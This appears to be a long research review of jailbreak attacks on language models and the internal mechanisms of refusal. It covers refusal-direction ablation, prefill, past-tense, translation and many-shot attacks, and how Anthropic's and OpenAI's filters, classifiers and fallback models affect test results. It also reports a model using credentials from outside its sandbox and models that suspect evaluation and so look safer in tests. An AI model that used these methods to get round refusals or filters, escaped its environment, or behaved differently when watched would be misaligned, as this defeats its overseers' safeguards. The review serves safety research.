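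After adversarial training, small changes in wording can affect whether a model refuses. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) tested politely worded harmful requests on Google's Gemma. The original model complied with 5%, one trained version with none and another with 10%. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reduced the task to never writing the word "purple", so that violations would be indisputable. Fine-tuning worked well on inputs like those in training, but a longer search still found optimized strings that defeated it.

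*ShallowDefend* reports much better transfer, but only between attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. The researchers trained models to commit to an explicit verdict on five families of these attacks, then tested them on three benchmarks that weren't part of the training. Across all five safety benchmarks in the study, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Llama's share reached only 58.5% on attacks written by people, the hardest of the three unfamiliar benchmarks.

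Some of that protection came from general caution. On one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama's refusal rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4% and Qwen's from 15.6% to 56.8%. A repair that makes a model refuse this much more often could weaken many unrelated attacks. Convincing evidence of a common cause would be that repairing one of the four failures weakened the other three while refusals of harmless requests stayed about the same.

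## Experiments inside open models

Retraining can fix a refusal failure without revealing how the model originally refused requests. Researchers with the full weights can study refusal more directly by changing a model's activations while it runs and checking whether refusal disappears or returns.

### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in the activations at the marker tokens that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer and marker token, they took the difference between the average activations on the two sets as a candidate direction. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and caused it when added, with little effect on the model's other behaviour.

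They repeated this for 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They removed the direction by subtracting it from the activations at every layer and token. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 JailbreakBench requests then refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may therefore represent some concept of danger, although a model that has begun to refuse might also generate a reason that fits the refusal.

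Removing the direction had little effect on the models' scores on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the altered models did consistently worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully and includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes that are similar to requests models refuse.

Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights and measured attack success on 159 requests from HarmBench. The success rate depended heavily on whether the model received its usual system prompt.

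| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. Further tests suggested that this difference is only part of the explanation, and that the two families may also respond differently to system prompts in general. With its system prompt, Llama 2 70B rarely produced harmful output even without its refusal direction, so instructions in the context could evidently keep its replies safe through some other mechanism.

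### Why one direction is not the whole mechanism

Removing a single direction can disable refusal even if refusal has several parts, as long as the other parts depend on that direction. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as more a proof that such a direction exists than a careful study of how best to extract it.

In a later study, summarized by Ifebi and colleagues, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones in activation space in which any direction could control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions differed, but those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusing requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities.

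Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect, increasing correct refusals but also wrong ones. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They found a core of features common to all the categories, and others specific to a category that affected the style of the refusal. The different directions can all cause refusal because they act on the same core.

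*Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a July 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, measured how well a single direction in a model's activations predicts refusal. Kwon used a weak prefill that left Qwen2.5-1.5B refusing 41 harmful requests and complying with 29. The best single direction distinguished refusals from compliance with an AUC of 0.73, while a probe that used the full activation reached about 0.85. With only 70 requests, the size of this gain is uncertain. Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters showed a similar gain, but Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B showed none. The number of directions involved in refusal therefore seems to vary even among small models.

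Kwon also switched off the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time, and refusal never fell. Switching them all off at once ended the refusals, but only because the model then wrote gibberish. These results are consistent with Arditi and colleagues' success in removing one direction, because many heads can contribute to the same direction.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

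Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, which helps explain what removing a refusal direction does. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the marker tokens after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. If that signal only triggers the refusal, removing it can make a model comply with a request that it still represents as harmful.

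When Zhao and colleagues left out the marker tokens after the request, refusals of harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. The models still received the whole request, so in some cases they needed the marker tokens to turn what they had detected in it into a refusal. Leaving the tokens out also made the input unlike anything in the models' chat training, which may account for part of the drop.

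The harmfulness direction could also cause refusal. In Llama 3, adding it at the best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, it caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. This fits a sequence in which the model detects harm and then usually, but not always, refuses.

Fine-tuning could break that link. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with complying answers. It began to accept new harmful instructions, but their harmfulness reading at the end of the request barely changed, and the refusal signal changed little. Zhao and colleagues infer that this training mainly affects the surface of the response, which is consistent with how quickly the fine-tuning attacks described earlier worked.

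### What a prefill cannot change

A prefill can't alter the activations over the request, because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. So it doesn't work by hiding the harm in the request. That leaves open how strongly the model had registered the harm and why that didn't stop the reply.

Kwon trained a linear probe on activations at the last token of the prompt to distinguish harmful AdvBench requests from ordinary instructions. The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8B). With a short agreeable prefill, the models complied with almost every harmful request. The probe's average score on the requests they complied with ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 across models, where 1 means harmful. Harmless requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged about 0.06.

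Kwon points out that the requests the models complied with had harm scores as high as the ones they refused, but this match shows little about why the models complied, because the two groups' activations are identical by construction. The models refused so few requests under the attack that the refused group had to be the same harmful requests without a prefill. The more useful finding is that the requests scored as clearly harmful even when the models complied. With the weak prefill, the models were somewhat more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores (AUC 0.63 to 0.72), so a stronger harm signal gave some protection.

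The probe might have measured the model's readiness to refuse rather than harm, because it read the last token of the prompt, close to where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. One of Kwon's controls counts against this. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, but those requests had an average probe score of only 0.23. The same control makes a keyword explanation unlikely, because harmful requests scored the same with and without such words, and the model refused them all.

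The scores also depend on where the requests came from. The average was only 0.49 on unsafe requests from another set, XSTest, so the range of 0.91 to 0.98 applies to requests like those the probe was trained on.

### Bringing refusal back during the reply

To test whether the harm signal could still affect refusal, Kwon added the harm direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations during a prefilled reply. The refusal rate rose from at most 7% to 48%, while adding random directions of the same size raised it to 14% on average. When Kwon computed the harm direction from a separate set of requests, the rates were 42% and 13%. Most of the increase therefore came from the harm signal, but some came from disturbing the activations in any direction.

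Kwon then varied where in the reply to add the signal. The tested stretch covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Onset of the reply only | 9% |

The first half consisted of the prefill and about seven generated tokens. Adding the signal to the generated tokens alone restored at most 3% of refusals, and adding it to the prefill and the very start of the reply restored about 10%. The signal had to cover both the prefill and several tokens after it. This supports the idea that refusal depends on the beginning of a reply, but that beginning is longer than one token.

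A larger intervention shows why such experiments need controls. Replacing the activation at the start of the reply with the average activation for harmful prompts restored refusal in every case, but so did using the average for harmless prompts. Both replacements only interrupted the continuation, after which the model defaulted to refusing.

Kwon got a stronger effect by copying the model's whole internal state instead of one direction. Kwon measured the difference between the model's average early activations with and without the prefill on 260 requests, then used it as the correction for 100 others. Applying the correction to the first half of the reply raised refusals to 74%, while a random change of the same size restored none. The same procedure reached 69% in Phi-3-mini. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, from 12% to 18%.

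### Evidence that a prefill works by ordinary continuation

The prefill might switch off a mechanism created by safety training, or the model might just continue the text in front of it. To compare these explanations, Kwon cut the attention from the early generated tokens to the prefill. As a control, Kwon cut an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

In the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, cutting attention to the prefill raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in the control. It also reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 51% to 18%. Making the same cut later in the reply had almost no effect.

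The base models provide the more important comparison, because they have no safety training for a prefill to defeat.

| Base model | Harmful content after a prefill | With early attention to the prefill cut | With other attention cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models therefore depended on the prefill much as the chat model did. Kwon concludes that most of a prefill's effect comes from ordinary text continuation. Safety training mainly determines what happens when the tendency to continue the text weakens, because only the chat model can then return to refusing. It also adds a slight tendency to refuse. When the cut lowered the probability of compliance, the share of the lost probability that went to refusal tokens was about eight times as large in the chat model as in the base model.

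This result supports the claim shared by shallow alignment, competing objectives and in-context conditioning that the model continues a pattern it could already continue before safety training, but it doesn't distinguish between the three explanations. The cut restored refusal in only about a quarter of cases, so a prefill must affect the reply through other routes too. Kwon found one at the early tokens of the reply, in the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The same route existed in the base model.

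The topic of the prefill also matters. When Kwon began the model's responses to harmful requests with an agreeable opening about a harmless subject, the model almost never refused, but it also gave no harmful instructions. The ordinary attack produced such instructions in 47% of cases. This agrees with the finding that, in larger models, an opening naming the harmful topic works better than generic agreement.

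*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) takes a related approach by identifying some attention heads as "safety" heads and others as "continuation" heads. To test their roles in a jailbreak, it multiplies a head's output h by a chosen factor w:

h′ = w · h

A factor above 1 strengthens the head's contribution, and one below 1 weakens it. If the two groups of heads do have opposite effects, competing objectives would be traceable to specific heads in the model. Kwon's finding that no single head is essential doesn't rule this out, because a group of heads can matter even when the model can do without any one of them.

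Kwon's results come from a single-author preprint and mostly from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon ran the main set of interventions only on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the prefill was less effective, and cutting attention to it didn't clearly restore refusal. Kwon does report several effects that failed their controls and withdraws an earlier claim, which makes the remaining results somewhat more credible.

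### Attacks that change the prompt

A prefill comes after the request, so it can't affect how the model processes the request. The other three attacks can, because they rewrite the request or put text before it. They may weaken the harm signal, the refusal signal or both.

Arditi and colleagues studied an attack on Qwen 1.8B that adds an optimized string after the request. For 128 harmful instructions, they measured how closely the activation at the last token of the input matched the refusal direction. The match stayed high when they added a random string, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions when they added the optimized one. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction also shifted much of their attention from the harmful request to the optimized string.

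This result comes from one string on one small model, and it shows only that the refusal signal weakened. Zhao and colleagues' measurements at the end of the request suggest that such strings usually leave the harm signal in place, while persuasive rewording can change it to indicate that the request is harmless. So two attacks on the same prompt can have similar effects on the refusal signal even when the model represents the request as harmful under one and harmless under the other.

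A prefill can't hide a request from a monitoring probe that reads the prompt before the reply starts, because the prefill doesn't change anything the probe reads. Kwon notes that a separate filter on the input has the same advantage. Either one could still miss a request that has been rewritten or translated.

### Attention heads tied to the past tense

*ASGuard* looks for the parts of a model that let past-tense requests through. The researchers tried 20 rewordings of each JailbreakBench request on four chat models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. They compared requests that the models refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense with requests that the models refused in both. In each group, they scored every connection between a model's components by how much it contributed to the difference between the past-tense and present-tense runs. They then selected the attention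 heads that mattered only when the attack succeeded.

Switching off those heads reduced the attack's success by 4 to 13 points, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 1 or 2. The table compares this with the full repair, which temporarily rescales the heads' output and trains the model to refuse in that state.

| Model | Past-tense success | With the heads off | After full repair | Harmless requests refused before repair | After repair |
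|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 29% | 8% | 28.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 41% | 8% | 12.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 34% | 19% | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 22% | 9% | 43.5% | 69.2% |

The heads clearly play a part, but most of the successful attacks still worked without them. The full repair worked much better, but it also made the models refuse many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These refusals rose more than fivefold in Qwen. General caution may therefore explain much of the repair's success, which makes that success weak evidence that the heads were the main cause. The repaired Llama also resisted optimized strings better, as a more cautious model would.

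A linear probe on individual heads in Llama could tell past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy. The researchers conclude that these heads detect the past tense and signal that the question is historical, which keeps refusal from starting even though the model has detected the harm. The first part of this account has some support, although 77% is modest for a tense detector. They infer the part about harm from Zhao and colleagues' work on other attacks, and didn't measure a harmfulness signal in their own past-tense requests.

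Measuring that signal at the end of the request, in both tenses, would help locate the failure. If the signal stayed strong in the past tense, the failure would lie between recognizing harm and refusing. If it weakened, the model would be treating the past-tense version as less harmful, one of the explanations Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed. Both would be cases of mismatched generalization, but they would need different fixes.

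### The refusal direction in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether each language has its own refusal direction. They translated harmful and harmless English instructions into 13 languages and tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Removing the direction found in English greatly increased compliance in every language where the models normally refused. Removing directions found in German, Chinese and Thai also raised compliance, to close to or above 90% in the three models tested.

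Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. Gemma 2 9B then complied with no harmful requests in most languages, though in Yoruba compliance fell only from 58% to 28%. Removing the direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, so even in Yoruba some of the model's refusals depended on the same direction as in English. Wang and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little training data.

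If the direction is so widely shared, something else must explain why translated requests get through. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. The score is near 1 when the groups are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba. Harmful requests that got past refusal lay between the two groups.

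The position of those requests supports the explanation better than the silhouette scores do. In Llama, Yoruba had a higher score than German (0.32 versus 0.22), although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how tightly the harmful requests in Yoruba cluster, which can raise the score even when the groups are poorly separated. If so, the score isn't a reliable measure of how well a language is protected.

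Wang and colleagues obtained better evidence by intervening directly. They subtracted the average activation of refused harmful requests from the average activation of harmful requests that got through. Adding this difference to the activations of refused requests let 20% to 70% of them through. Subtracting it from the activations of requests that had got through made the model refuse nearly all of them. Where a request's activations lie therefore affects whether the model refuses.

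These measurements came from the layer where refusal starts, and Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as downstream of the point where a model identifies harm. The measurements therefore can't show whether a model missed the harm or recognized it and still didn't refuse. The relative share of these two failures differed between Gemma and Qwen in Aziz and colleagues' tests.

### Whether the four attacks act at one point

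Many-shot jailbreaking puts its examples before the request, so they can affect the activations at every token of both the request and the reply. Chen and colleagues measured the drift at the last token of the input, which is consistent with this, but the measurement can't show whether the model had stopped detecting harm or only stopped preparing to refuse. Anil and colleagues found that unrelated speaker labels came to resemble the real ones, which suggests an even earlier effect on how the model processes the dialogue.

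| Attack | Where it changes the input | Effect on activations over the request | Evidence from inside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | After the request | None | Harm signal intact, early reply follows the prefill |
| Past tense | In the request | Possible | Certain attention heads contribute, harm signal not measured |
| Low-resource language | In the request | Possible | Same refusal direction, weaker separation of harmful requests |
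| Many-shot jailbreaking | Before the request | Possible | State before the reply moves towards that of harmless requests |

The four attacks therefore don't all act at the same point. Translation sometimes interferes with the model's recognition of the request, which prefilling can't do. But in all four, the model fails to begin or resume a refusal early in its reply. A shared weakness at that stage could explain why such different attacks have the same visible result, even if the models went wrong in different ways beforehand.

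This also explains how one repair can help against several attacks without fixing the weakness specific to each. Strengthening refusal early in the reply could stop a prefill attack, and it might stop a translated request that the model detects as harmful, but it wouldn't help if the model never detected the harm.

### From small open models to larger proprietary ones

A prefill also couldn't change how a larger model represents harm at the request's tokens, as long as later tokens can't affect earlier ones in that model. But the strength of that representation and its effect on the reply could be quite different from those in a smaller model.

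Even the small models differ internally in ways their behaviour doesn't reveal. Zhao and colleagues found strong refusal signals in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. *ASGuard* reports that Phi-3-mini was too sensitive for the paper's changes to attention heads. It also warns that models with other architectures, or models trained on another model's outputs, may compute refusal differently.

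Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, showed in a controlled setting that training history alone can produce such differences. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout, while others saw mostly one task at first and an equal mix by the end. They compared only the models that had learned both tasks well.

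Disabling the second attention layer cut the scores of the models with balanced training to 52% and 43% on the two tasks. The models initially trained mostly on one task fell to 2% on copying the first symbol but still scored 99% on copying the last. Two models could therefore do the same tasks equally well with different internal parts.

The difference also affected refusal when Bruijns and colleagues trained the models to refuse one of the two tasks. The models with balanced training often began to refuse the other task too, while the rest mostly didn't. These were tiny networks with artificial tasks, so the result doesn't predict how any commercial model works, but it shows why identical refusals or failures aren't enough to infer identical mechanisms. Outsiders seldom know the order in which a proprietary model learned its tasks.

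The models in these experiments differ from current proprietary systems in how they reason as well as in size. The largest model Arditi and colleagues tested had 72 billion parameters, though researchers have also suppressed refusal in a larger reasoning model, the edited GPT-OSS-120B described earlier. But the detailed experiments on prefilling, tense and language used ordinary chat models that answer without a long chain of thought. In models where refusal depends mainly on reasoning, as it appears to in GPT-OSS, researchers may need to look beyond the first half of a short reply to explain it.

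## What is known of proprietary systems in service

An outside test of a proprietary service measures the model together with its filters, the rules about what callers may send, and sometimes a second model that answers instead. OpenAI's o1 models are a useful case because the researchers who tested them also counted how often a filter intervened.

### The filter in front of o1

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that OpenAI's input filters, which were active even through the API, blocked an average of 78% of direct harmful requests to the two o1 models but only 27% of past-tense rewordings. The researchers had no access to the filters and hadn't designed the rewordings to get past them.

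The success rates for direct requests (3% and 2%) therefore don't show how often the models themselves would have refused. Without the filters, direct requests would have succeeded about 2.5% of the time on average if the models had refused every blocked request, and about 81% if they had answered every one. The past-tense attack also averaged about 81% across the two models, so these figures alone can't rule out that the filters produced the whole difference between the tenses.

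That extreme is very unlikely. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, complied with only 1% of the same direct requests, and o1 apparently refused most of the direct requests that reached it. But o1's filters let through only the requests they classed as least alarming, so these aren't a fair sample of the full set.

Mismatched generalization fits the filters' failure better than the competing explanations do. An input filter doesn't write the reply, so a weakness in the reply's first tokens can't explain why the filter missed a request. It also has no long run of complying examples to continue. But a classifier that learned mainly from present-tense harmful requests could have the same gap as a model trained on similar requests. OpenAI built both the classifier and the model, and could easily have used overlapping data to train them.

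Another possible explanation is that the filter and o1 represent past-tense questions in similar ways, which could happen if OpenAI built the filter from a language model. A third is that OpenAI tuned the filter to avoid blocking harmless requests. Most questions about the past are harmless, so such a filter would let more of them through, even if it shared no defect with o1. Some rewordings may also have lost part of what made the original request harmful.

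The shared blind spot is therefore at least as much evidence of a common gap in training data as of common internals. Measuring how often the filters block future-tense requests and harmless history questions would help separate the explanations. If the filters blocked future-tense questions as often as direct requests, the likely cause would be the past tense, whereas if they blocked past- and future-tense questions equally rarely, the likely cause would be the question form.

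The filters also had a limited effect because the attack allowed 20 different wordings of each request. Suppose that a filter blocks each wording with probability b, that the model complies with probability p when a wording gets through, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − (1 − b)p)^k

With p at 0.2 and 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 99% without a filter and 96% with a filter that blocks 27% of wordings. Even with a filter that blocked 78%, the chance would be 59%. In practice some requests are harder than others, but the o1 results show that the blocks didn't all fall on the same requests. If 27% is the share of all attempts blocked, and the blocks had always hit the same requests, the attack could have succeeded on at most 73% of requests, less than the 81% it averaged.

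Andriushchenko and Flammarion also suggest that o1's reasoning works like an implicit output filter, because a natural break separates it from the answer. That gives o1 at least two points where it can refuse a request, and a tester who sees only the final text may not know where it refused.

### How Claude's interface reports a block

Anthropic's API now gives callers more information about blocked requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among the models with safety classifiers that can decline a request. When a classifier blocks a request, the API returns "refusal" as the reason for stopping, usually with a category. The named categories are cyber harm, biological harm, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms.

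The category can also be empty, which Anthropic describes as a normal, permanent value. When it is, what declined the request is less clear. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, an Anthropic guide for developers, distinguish classifier blocks from the model's own refusals but state that both return the same stop reason. Anthropic's page on streaming refusals instead links that stop reason to classifiers, which it says were introduced with the Claude 4 models. Older Anthropic documentation said the stop reason meant that Claude itself had declined, but referred readers to the API's safety filters for more information.

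A careful tester can still learn something from the point at which a reply stopped.

| What the caller receives | Likely cause | What it shows about the requested model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that declines | The model refused | It can refuse this request |
| A classifier category and no output | A classifier stopped the request before a reply | Nothing about whether it would have refused |
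| A classifier category after part of a reply | A classifier stopped the reply midway | It had begun to reply, possibly by complying |
| The "refusal" stop reason with no category | A classifier or the model declined | Unclear |
| An answer marked as another model's | A fallback model took over | Little, because the answer isn't its own |

The third case, in which a classifier interrupts the model's reply, is the most useful for studying refusal. If the partial reply contains harmful content, the classifier blocked a jailbreak that the model would have allowed. An attack success rate that counts only completed replies would record this as resistance. The partial text is needed to identify these cases, because the model could also have been declining or writing something harmless when it was interrupted.

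Classifiers also differ between models and topics. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers on Fable 5 cover much more, and Bricken and colleagues describe them as deliberately conservative, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Differences in how the two services respond to hacking requests would therefore partly reflect which topics Anthropic chose to filter.

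In the persuasion tests on Anthropic's 2026 models, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8. Some of its advantage may come from Anthropic's newer classifiers, since Opus 4.8 isn't on the company's list of models that have them. The classifiers can't fully explain the results, because Fable 5.1 has them too and did worse than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's billing rules give a rough idea of which classifiers make more mistakes. The company charges for requests blocked before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these included biological harm but not cyber or general harms. Testers therefore have particular reason not to treat a cyber block as proof that a request was harmful.

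Bricken and colleagues also warn that resending a blocked request to the same model triggers the block again. Repetition helps against a model because its replies vary at random, but it helps less against a classifier that gives the same result for the same text. Rewording the request changes the input to both. Two studies that each allow 20 attempts may therefore get different results if one repeats the request unchanged and the other rewords it each time.

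### When another model answers

Callers can have the API pass a blocked request to a fallback model, so a block doesn't always end in a refusal. Anthropic recommends a fallback model for some categories of block. The response includes the name of the model that answered, but a tester who records only the text could credit Fable with a harmful or harmless answer that came from Opus.

Conversations over several turns are harder to test. Once a conversation has switched to the fallback model, the API can send later turns directly to that model for about an hour. Because no model declined those turns, the content of the reply has no marker for the switch, although the usage record still shows it. A test that gradually leads up to a harmful request might therefore begin on one model and finish on another.

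The response format can also hide what the first model did. When the API streams a reply, the caller sees the first model's partial text before the switch. Without streaming, the API leaves that text out and the fallback model starts over, so the request appears to have been blocked before the first model wrote anything. The usage record still includes the first model's output tokens, so the caller can tell that it generated something but not what it generated, and some of those tokens may have been reasoning.

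In June 2026, Anthropic also changed a safeguard that would have been even harder to detect. It limited how well Fable 5 could help develop frontier language models. A Hacker News comment posted on the day of release quotes the first version of the *System Card* as stating that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". A forum comment is a weak source on its own, but the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 confirms that an earlier version described different safeguards. The revised card describes a safeguard that triggers a fallback to an Opus model and is now the same kind as the others.

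Those requests weren't the kind that jailbreak studies normally test, but the episode shows that a service can restrict a model without refusing or blocking requests. A tester who received a deliberately weakened answer might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. Judges that only check for refusal phrases would count the answer as a successful attack, while those that require specific harmful details would count it as a failure.

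### Prefilling after Claude 4.6

Anthropic once recommended prefilling, but its *Prompting best practices* states, in a section on migrating older prompts, that Claude models from 4.6 on and Claude Mythos Preview reject it. Earlier models still accept it.

Anthropic's stated reason is that models have become better at following instructions, so most tasks that used prefilling no longer need it. It gives no safety reason there. It lists avoiding unnecessary refusals among the former uses, and says a clear request should now be enough because Claude has become much better at refusing appropriately. Developers with legitimate purposes had evidently been using prefilling to get past refusals, as attackers do.

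Removing prefilling protects the service, but it doesn't show that the model would now recover from a harmful opening. Requests to Opus 4.8 normally can't supply the start of a reply for it to continue, but Bricken and colleagues describe an exception. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a reply, the caller may have Opus 4.8 continue from the unfinished text. Opus 4.8 can therefore still continue a reply it didn't begin, and the restriction is in the interface.

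Anthropic has closed other routes that researchers used to study refusal:

- Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Sonnet 5 rejects non-default sampling settings. Qi and colleagues had used such settings to show that Llama-2-7B could produce a harmful opening without any prefill.
- Fable 5 and Mythos 5 always use adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason, and never return the raw chain of thought. Outsiders therefore can't check whether harmful content appears in the reasoning before a refusal, as Struppek and colleagues found in several open-weight models.
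- Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, the model in Zhang and colleagues' prefilling test, on June 15, 2026. Researchers can apply for continued access to the model, but an ordinary API request to it now fails.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic still includes among its current models, is an exception to this pattern. It predates the 4.6 models, so testers should still be able to prefill its replies when extended thinking is off. But it is a small, older model, so the results might not hold for Fable or the later Opus models.

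Many-shot jailbreaking is different, because Anthropic still lets callers supply assistant messages earlier in the conversation. There is also more room for examples. In the 2024 experiments on Claude 2.0, 205 examples took up nearly 70,000 tokens. Fable 5 has a context of a million tokens, and although its tokenizer splits the same text into roughly 30% more tokens, it could fit more than 2,000 examples of the same length.

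If the power law for Claude 2.0 still applied with the same constants, an attack of that size would be much stronger than any in the original study. Testers could check this, and because the API usually labels classifier blocks, they could count those blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

The best way to separate a model's behavior from its filter's effects is to run the same model without the filter. Anthropic effectively sells such a pair. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added to Fable. If both received the same requests in those fields, differences beyond normal random variation would come mainly from the safeguards.

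Most outsiders can't easily make that comparison, because organizations have to apply for Mythos access through Anthropic's verification programs. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity program can also use Mythos 5.2, but through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities. The pair is also less informative about subjects such as fraud or harassment, for which Anthropic describes no comparable difference in safeguards.

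Blocking can change considerably between versions of a proprietary model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of its products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests.

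Anthropic claims that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, and if users sent similar requests to both versions, the old ones must have blocked many requests that posed little danger. The drop in blocks can't confirm the claim, because a classifier that missed more harmful requests would also block less. Testing the claim would require knowing what share of known harmful requests and what share of harmless ones each version blocked.

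Outside institutes sometimes get access earlier than other testers. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. The main behavioural figures in Help Net Security's account come from Anthropic's own tests of whether the model would break out of a restricted computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside that environment in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. A model can improve on this measure without getting better at refusing past-tense or translated requests, so the figure can't be used as a refusal rate.

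Both 5.2 models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The same problem could affect refusal tests, since standard lists of harmful requests are easy to recognise as tests. A model that refused more often when it suspected a test would look safer in a published study than it is in service.

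### How current the published figures are

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company's work on dangerous capabilities included testing "helpful-only" versions, from which it had removed safeguards and harmlessness training. Anthropic could use such versions to measure how much of a service's resistance comes from refusal training and how much from filters.

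The card's refusal tests cover single requests, conversations over several turns and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. Anthropic added harder versions because models were approaching the maximum score on the older ones. The contents list has no separate section on prefilling, though the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had one. This fits with the removal of prefilling from the 4.6 models, but Anthropic may still test for the weakness internally. The card puts the UK AI Security Institute's work under its alignment assessment, separate from these refusal tests.

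Most of the figures that bear directly on the four failures come from the independent studies described earlier. They are best read as results for whole services, because a call to a public API passes through any filters the company applies there. Zhang and colleagues' prefilling result on Claude Sonnet 4 is easier to interpret than most, because Sonnet 4 seldom refused and a filter could only have made the system look safer. Said and Sani measured high success rates for past-tense requests, so neither the model nor any filter stopped those requests either. The maximum scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on *AIR-BENCH Live* could reflect a well-trained model, an effective filter or both.

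None of the past-tense, prefilling or many-shot results described earlier comes from a proprietary model released in 2026, either. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have multilingual scores but no separate figure for low-resource languages. These results therefore can't show whether Fable 5.2 or its competitors still have any of the four weaknesses, though developers and institutes may have newer measurements.
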